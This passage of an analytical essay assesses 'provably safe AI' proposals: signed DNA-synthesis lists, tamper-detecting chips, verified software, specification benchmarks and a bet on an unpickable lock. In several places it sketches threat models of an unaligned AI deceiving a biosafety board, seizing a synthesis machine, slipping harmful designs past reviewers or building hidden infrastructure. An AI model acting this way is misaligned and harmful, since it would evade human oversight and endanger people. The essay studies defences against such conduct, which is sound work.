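Together, the two premises imply that the machine makes only harmless sequences. The proof establishes the first, that the machine makes only sequences on the signed list. The second, that every sequence on the list is harmless, is a belief about the board's judgement. Using a signed list therefore amounts to admitting that nobody has a formal specification of a harmless sequence, and people still decide case by case which sequences to allow.

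Even with this concession, a proof would be useful. Without a reliable lock, an AI could obtain dangerous DNA by deceiving the board or by taking control of the machine. A proof could rule out the second route, at least for the attacks it models. The board can also take weeks over a difficult sequence and consult specialists, without having to define harm. But an AI that understood biology much better than the board might design a sequence whose danger no member recognised. If the board approved it, even a perfect lock would let the machine make it.

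### What the defenders had claimed

In a January 2025 comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed "some kind of automatic system to determine which DNA sequences are safe". He said they had assumed a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and that the safety problem was the much simpler one of stopping a rogue AI from making anything else.

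The 2023 paper partly supports him. Its "provable contracts", the rules that would govern sensitive hardware, can work by checking cryptographic signatures. So a "proof of safety" for a synthesis machine could mean a proof that the board had signed the order. But according to the same sentence, AI for biochemical design would not synthesise designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". This is a claim about the designs themselves, and the sentence mentions no list or board. A list is also an odd fit for an AI that invents new molecules.

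The 2024 paper, which both men co-wrote, is harder to reconcile with his comment, because its bioengineering agent is an automatic system for judging sequences. The paper has 17 authors, who may not all agree with every example, but readers could reasonably take this one as part of the proposal.

One commenter on Dickson's post complained that he had attacked a stronger claim than the defenders had made, since they proposed checking narrower questions than whether arbitrary DNA is safe. The commenter cited a passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues list synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easier tasks that need no complex specification. That passage does make a narrower claim, but Dickson was responding to the same paper's example about harmful applications. His argument is fair against that example and against "provably safe for humans", but it does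 not refute the signed list, which needs no simulation of a body.

### Does the proof describe this machine?

Dickson's objection that a proof may not describe the physical machine does apply to the signed list. The wiring may differ from the design, or a chip may contain a defect or a hidden backdoor. To check, an inspector might have to take the machine apart down to its smallest components, and that much access would create security risks of its own.

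In response, the defenders propose hardware that detects tampering. A sealed chip holds a secret key and erases it if sensors detect signs of interference, such as changes in temperature, pressure or electric field. Engineers call this zeroisation. Ammann adds that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system.

Suppose an inspector checks a machine once, seals it and records the public key that matches its secret one. Anyone can later send the machine a random number to sign. A correct reply shows that the chip still has its key, so the sensors have not detected tampering since the inspection. This could replace much of the continuing inspection that Dickson thinks necessary. Omohundro says the protection must be part of the machine's core operation. Otherwise, a correct reply would show only that the chip was intact, and the rest of the machine might have changed.

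The first inspection still has to be right. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip's design. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. Tamper sensors would not detect this, because the flaw was there before anyone sealed the machine. The paper proposes protecting factories, tracking components after manufacture and designing hardware so that flaws are easier to see. It also lists provable tamper detection among its unsolved challenge problems, and notes that attackers could use self-destructing parts to disable machines.

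All of these are model gaps, since the requirement that the machine make nothing unsigned is clear in every case. They are serious, but engineers have a far better description of a chip than biologists have of a human body.

### Screening rules in 2025 and 2026

Official screening in the United States also relies on people to decide which sequences are dangerous. The US health department issued its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) after discussions among federal agencies and two rounds of public comment. The White House science office then encouraged suppliers to adopt comprehensive, verifiable screening in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

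The 2024 framework asks suppliers to screen for "sequences of concern", which include sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Suppliers should also try to screen for other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Makers of benchtop machines should build them so that they cannot start synthesis until they have checked the sequence against regularly updated databases. An interagency group was to assess the science before the definition of "sequences of concern" changed in October 2026.

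This is close to an avoid-set. The framework lets a sequence go ahead unless screening flags it, so an unrecognised danger may get through, whereas Omohundro's rule makes the machine refuse any unfamiliar sequence until the board signs it. Screening also has to deal with intentions, which analysing a molecule cannot reveal. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, explains the risk in terms of people who lack "a legitimate and peaceful purpose".

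The framework is a condition of federal funding for life-science research, not a general legal duty. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, funding recipients must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that meet the framework's requirements. An executive order of 5 May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework, and as of 4 September 2026 ASPR was still waiting for the new version.

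The order also called for legislative proposals to deal with work that receives no federal money. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by an American advocacy group, urged the White House to seek clearer authority from Congress to regulate synthesis, including benchtop machines. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports an open letter of 3 June 2026 in which researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening.

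## Verified software, and specifications written with AI help

Software gives the defenders their best case. Computers follow exact rules, so engineers can often describe everything that a requirement refers to, which nobody can do for a human body. In his replies to Dickson's 2024 post, Omohundro said he was focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. He wants systems with a proof that no adversary of a specified class can break a stated safety criterion, such as keeping a cryptographic key secret. The 2023 paper's example, that nobody gains access without valid credentials, becomes

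for every session s that the system opens, the system has first checked a valid credential for s.

This formula refers only to events inside the system, so nobody has to define harm first. It still leaves a specification gap. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has a valid credential, so the system satisfies the formula when it lets the attacker in. But engineers know about stolen passwords and can tighten the formula, for example by also requiring a physical key.

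Engineers have already built some software to this standard. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites seL4, a verified operating system kernel, and a programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, that showed formal methods could feasibly eliminate all exploitable bugs. The work took a great deal of labour, but Ammann expects AI to reduce the amount needed. She prefers proving software correct to using AI only to find bugs, because attackers can use a bug-finder as easily as defenders can.

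A proof about a program still assumes that the software underneath it works. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library. The tester ran it on many generated inputs and found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. The error was in the Lean runtime, the code that supports programs written in the Lean language while they run. This is a familiar kind of model gap, since engineers could specify and verify the runtime too.

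### A program's own behaviour, and its effects elsewhere

One commenter on Dickson's post, an enthusiast for proof-carrying code, thought engineers would eventually be able to prove that a program always behaves as its author wants. Proving that it resists attack seemed to the commenter mostly the same problem, but proving that it is no threat to other systems seemed an entirely different one.

Suppose the program exchanges messages with other computers on the internet, and one of them is an outdated database server with an undiscovered flaw that a certain series of ordinary requests will trigger. Forbidding all effects on other computers would make the program useless. A specification that forbids only the dangerous requests would have to list them, which nobody can do while the flaws are undiscovered. The verifier would also need the code of every server the program might contact.

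The defenders can answer by protecting the servers instead. If engineers prove that a server meets its specification whatever requests arrive, no program can make it break that specification, and nobody needs a list of dangerous requests. A requirement about a program's effects on other systems then becomes many requirements about how each system behaves. Omohundro's plan to rebuild infrastructure would achieve roughly this, and it is a good answer for attacks on computers. It does not protect servers that nobody has rebuilt, and Omohundro expects a difficult period in which older systems remain vulnerable.

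Software verification also leaves out harm that occurs while every computer works correctly. Before a hurricane, a program might buy every seat on every flight out of a city. Each airline's server would process each purchase as specified, and thousands of people would be stranded. To forbid this, someone would have to specify which effects on other people are unacceptable. Omohundro's list of things to protect includes social mechanisms, which he wants to make invulnerable to manipulation. That requirement raises the same difficulty as requiring that a chatbot not misinform.

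Another commenter suggested that an unaligned AGI could avoid the protected infrastructure by building its own somewhere hidden, underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that the problem was "potentially huge" and said he did not yet understand the dynamics well.

### Design rules and a designer who looks for gaps

Omohundro points to bridges as evidence that formal rules can work in the physical world. About five million bridges exist, and they rarely fail, because engineers have precise rules for designing them. He proposes writing the rules in Lean, which can also check proofs, so that "this design follows the rules" becomes a theorem that an AI could prove and anyone could check. The rules would take the place of a general definition of a safe bridge.

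A commenter replied that the rules work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules left out. Suppose the rules require a bridge to carry a certain load and withstand the steady push of a 150 km/h wind. A hostile designer could choose a deck so light and narrow that a much weaker wind sets it twisting until it breaks. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed this way by accident in 1940, in a wind of about 65 km/h.

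The good record of bridges is therefore evidence about the designs that well-meaning engineers tend to produce. It is weaker evidence about an AI that searches a far larger range of designs, even if its only goal is to save steel. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He still saw value in a proof that a design follows the rules, because people would no longer have to trust an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt. He also wanted engineers to describe a class of adversaries and prove that none of their possible actions can break the system. Methods such as branch and bound make this more practical by dividing the possible actions into groups and ruling out whole groups at once. But the search covers only the actions that someone has included.

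Omohundro's own example shows how a specification can leave out a hazard. In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and the collapse killed six people. Omohundro asked whether the bridge's designers could have anticipated in 1977 that this might happen. One commenter answered that engineers could at most prove that a modelled power supply survives a listed range of threats. Omohundro replied that engineers cannot prevent every physical failure but can bound the probability of failure and limit the damage. It would be useful to have a way of finding missing rules, such as a rule that piers must withstand a ship's impact, before an accident makes them obvious.

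### How AI could refine a specification

Ammann hopes that AI can find them. She suggests using narrow AI systems to look for surprising implications of a specification, or counterexamples to it, and show these to the people who wrote it. People would still audit the result, because a fully automated process would expose them to the AI's mistakes or to deliberate deception.

1. A person describes a requirement in ordinary language, and the AI drafts a formal specification.
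2. The AI searches for an output that meets the draft but that the person would probably reject.
3. The person looks at the output and accepts or rejects it.
4. If the person rejects it, the AI amends the draft to exclude it and searches again.

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the input is 2, 1, 2.

| Specification so far | Output that meets it | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list | Add that the output contains exactly the input's items |
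| It is also made up of the same numbers as the input | 1, 2 | Add that each number appears as often as in the input |
| Each number also appears as often as in the input | 1, 2, 2 | None |

An empty list is in order because it has no two items in the wrong order. The output 1, 2 passes because the AI translated "exactly the input's items" as a statement about which numbers occur and left out how often each occurs, which the person also meant. Kleppmann expects AI to help translate between ordinary and formal language, and regards such lost subtleties as a manageable risk. The risk is manageable here because, after the last amendment, any list of numbers has only one output that meets the specification. The AI can prove this, so everyone knows that no wrong output still passes.

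The procedure depends on the person, who can see at once that an empty list is wrong. The procedure could also improve an avoid-set. For the chemical tank whose lining gives off a poisonous vapour at 48°C, an AI that had read about such linings might suggest that 49°C meets the 50°C limit but would poison the workers. A chemist could test this and lower the limit, and the test result would not depend on anyone's values.

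People may disagree about which outputs a general ban on harm should reject. Bob and the maker of his self-driving car may disagree about whether the car should have alerted him before steering into the fence. The AI cannot amend the draft until someone, such as a court or voters, settles the disagreement, though it would have helped by finding the case. But the sorting specification was complete when only one output remained, and there is no similar test for a definition of harm.

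People may also accept a harmful output because they cannot foresee its effects, as a biosafety board might with a new DNA sequence, and the specification then goes uncorrected. The AI could explain the danger, but the board would then have to trust the AI's honesty and knowledge of biology, and the proof was supposed to remove the need for that trust.

In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro call for several research projects, including ways to assure that a specification is complete. They also propose a library of reusable specifications, so that people would not have to rediscover the same gaps. A commenter with a background in cryptography was less hopeful, because experts in that field had taken decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler. AI may shorten this work, but cryptographers at least had a precise subject and could show one another attacks that everyone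 recognised as such.

### Benchmarks for proofs and specifications

In a 2025 talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI had a success rate of 82 per cent at writing a program and a proof that the program meets a given specification in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover. The rate was 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. On the easier task of proving that an existing Dafny program meets its specification, the rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Tegmark described the harder task as one "where humans just write the spec" and AI does the rest.

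The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. "Vericoding" is their word for generating verified code from a formal specification. Every task supplied the specification, and the AI had to fill in the program and proof. Bursuc and colleagues call writing specifications an important problem but leave it aside. They also found that adding a plain-language description made no significant difference to the success rate. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes between the properties people want and the specification, which may or may not ensure them, and the benchmark starts after the specification has been written.

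AI produced some of the supplied specifications by translating them from other formal languages or from ordinary descriptions. Bursuc and colleagues used an AI model to compare the translations with their originals, partly to catch any that replaced a real requirement with one that is always true. When they then inspected a random sample by hand, they still found "a handful" of specifications with trivial solutions, either because the translation had lost something or because the human author had never captured the whole description. A program can therefore pass with a valid proof and still not do what was intended.

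*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested specification writing directly, on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the tasks. It wrote a sound and complete specification, roughly one that accepts every right result and rejects every wrong one, for 52.3 per cent. It produced a valid proof for only 4.9 per cent, with one attempt per task.

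One task is to remove the item at a given position from a list. For example, removing the third item from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 should give 1, 2, 4, 5. The specification has three clauses about the output, and each rules out a mistake that the other two allow.

| Clause | Wrong output that only this clause excludes |
|---|---|
| The output is one item shorter than the input | 1, 2, 4 |
| Items before the removed one stay the same | 2, 2, 4, 5 |
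| Items after it move one place to the left | 1, 2, 4, 4 |

An AI that forgot any one clause would leave a gap, even in a task this simple.

These results date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the 52.3 per cent figure does not show what AI can do now. But o3 was far better at writing specifications than at proving that programs met them, the opposite of what Dickson expected. For small programs, this supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that the proof is one of the hard steps.

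We can infer little about harm from this test, because people had already done the difficult part. Some of the original task descriptions were too short and ambiguous to formalise, so Ye and colleagues rewrote them to clarify the intention. They also had a correct specification for every task, against which they could score the AI's attempt. A test of how well AI specifies harm would need an agreed specification of harm for comparison, and anyone who had one could use it directly.

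### The forecasts of 2024

In 2024 Omohundro wrote that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and that he believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The forecast about theorems was right, and if anything too cautious. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 50 per cent in mid-2024 to 99.6 per cent in August 2025. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), Sophie Huiberts describes AI solutions to what she calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is a Lean-checked disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges you must follow to get from one corner of a high-dimensional polyhedron to another.

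Limited proving ability is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt provably safe AI. But the conjecture had an exact statement, because mathematicians had long agreed on the definitions of a polyhedron, an edge and polynomial growth. Lean confirms that the proof establishes a formal statement, and a mathematician can compare that statement with the conjecture. Nobody has a similar statement for "this program harms no one", so there is nothing for a better prover to prove.

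Goldhaber and Omohundro imagined that in 2025 a specialised model would turn existing code and documentation into verified replacements, and that the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. This did not happen. After AI had become very good at finding vulnerabilities, a post on kirancodes.me warned of a looming crisis because most software in use was never built to withstand such scrutiny. The difficulty of writing specifications is only part of the explanation. One commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay had predicted that the main delays would come from changing how programmers work and replacing existing infrastructure. Omohundro suspected that big changes would have to wait for disasters caused by AI.

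Dickson forecast that AI would give major help in verifying solutions to the significant threats only once superintelligence arrived, if at all. He pointed to the millions of hours that experts had already spent on modelling without success. That failure is now weaker evidence that AI will fail too, because AI has solved mathematical problems that generations of experts could not. The mathematical results do not refute his forecast, however, since he had granted that AI would help with proofs.

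The comparison is limited because a checker in mathematics can immediately verify an AI's proof, so the AI can make thousands of attempts. A model of human biology requires experiments, and a specification of harm requires people to decide what they mean by harm. AI could speed up the experiments and help prepare the decisions, but it couldn't replace either. Dickson's forecast already looks too pessimistic for secure software, where AI can help with every step. Whether it is also too pessimistic for threats that depend on bodies and minds remains an open question.

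### A bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list also includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would succeed. He had declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, partly because he thought defining a world model and a safety specification posed fatal practical difficulties. He challenged readers to specify safety for a biology laboratory in a way that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for research on altering wild populations.

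Another participant accepted Hatfield-Dodds's bet, staking $1,000 against his $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified lock design, the proof covers mechanical picking, and at least three consistent copies exist. The design must also allow at least a thousand different keys. If such a lock exists, experts get the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed, and the other participant wins if credible attempts fail.

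The participants soon had trouble specifying what counts as picking a lock. One asked about a custom device that works mechanically but in a way no locksmith would expect, and joked about a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another asked about an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its own shape. A third argued against settling the definition in advance, because any definition would have unexpected holes and finding a sound one was a large part of the challenge. The bettors agreed to let an arbiter settle disputes.

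Omohundro suggested a design that would avoid much of this. Lockpicking relies on the same parts of a lock both sensing the key's shape and checking whether it is right. He would separate these functions, so that nothing within an attacker's reach carries information about the correct key. "No information about the key reaches the keyhole" is easier to specify than "nobody can pick the lock", and it covers tools nobody has invented yet, though it would not stop someone from stealing the key.

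The participant who had accepted the bet later put their chance of winning below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede, since AI might still speed up the work. If Hatfield-Dodds wins at the deadline on 31 December 2026 because nobody has tried to build the lock, the result will be stronger evidence that little effort has gone into such projects than that the proof is impossible.
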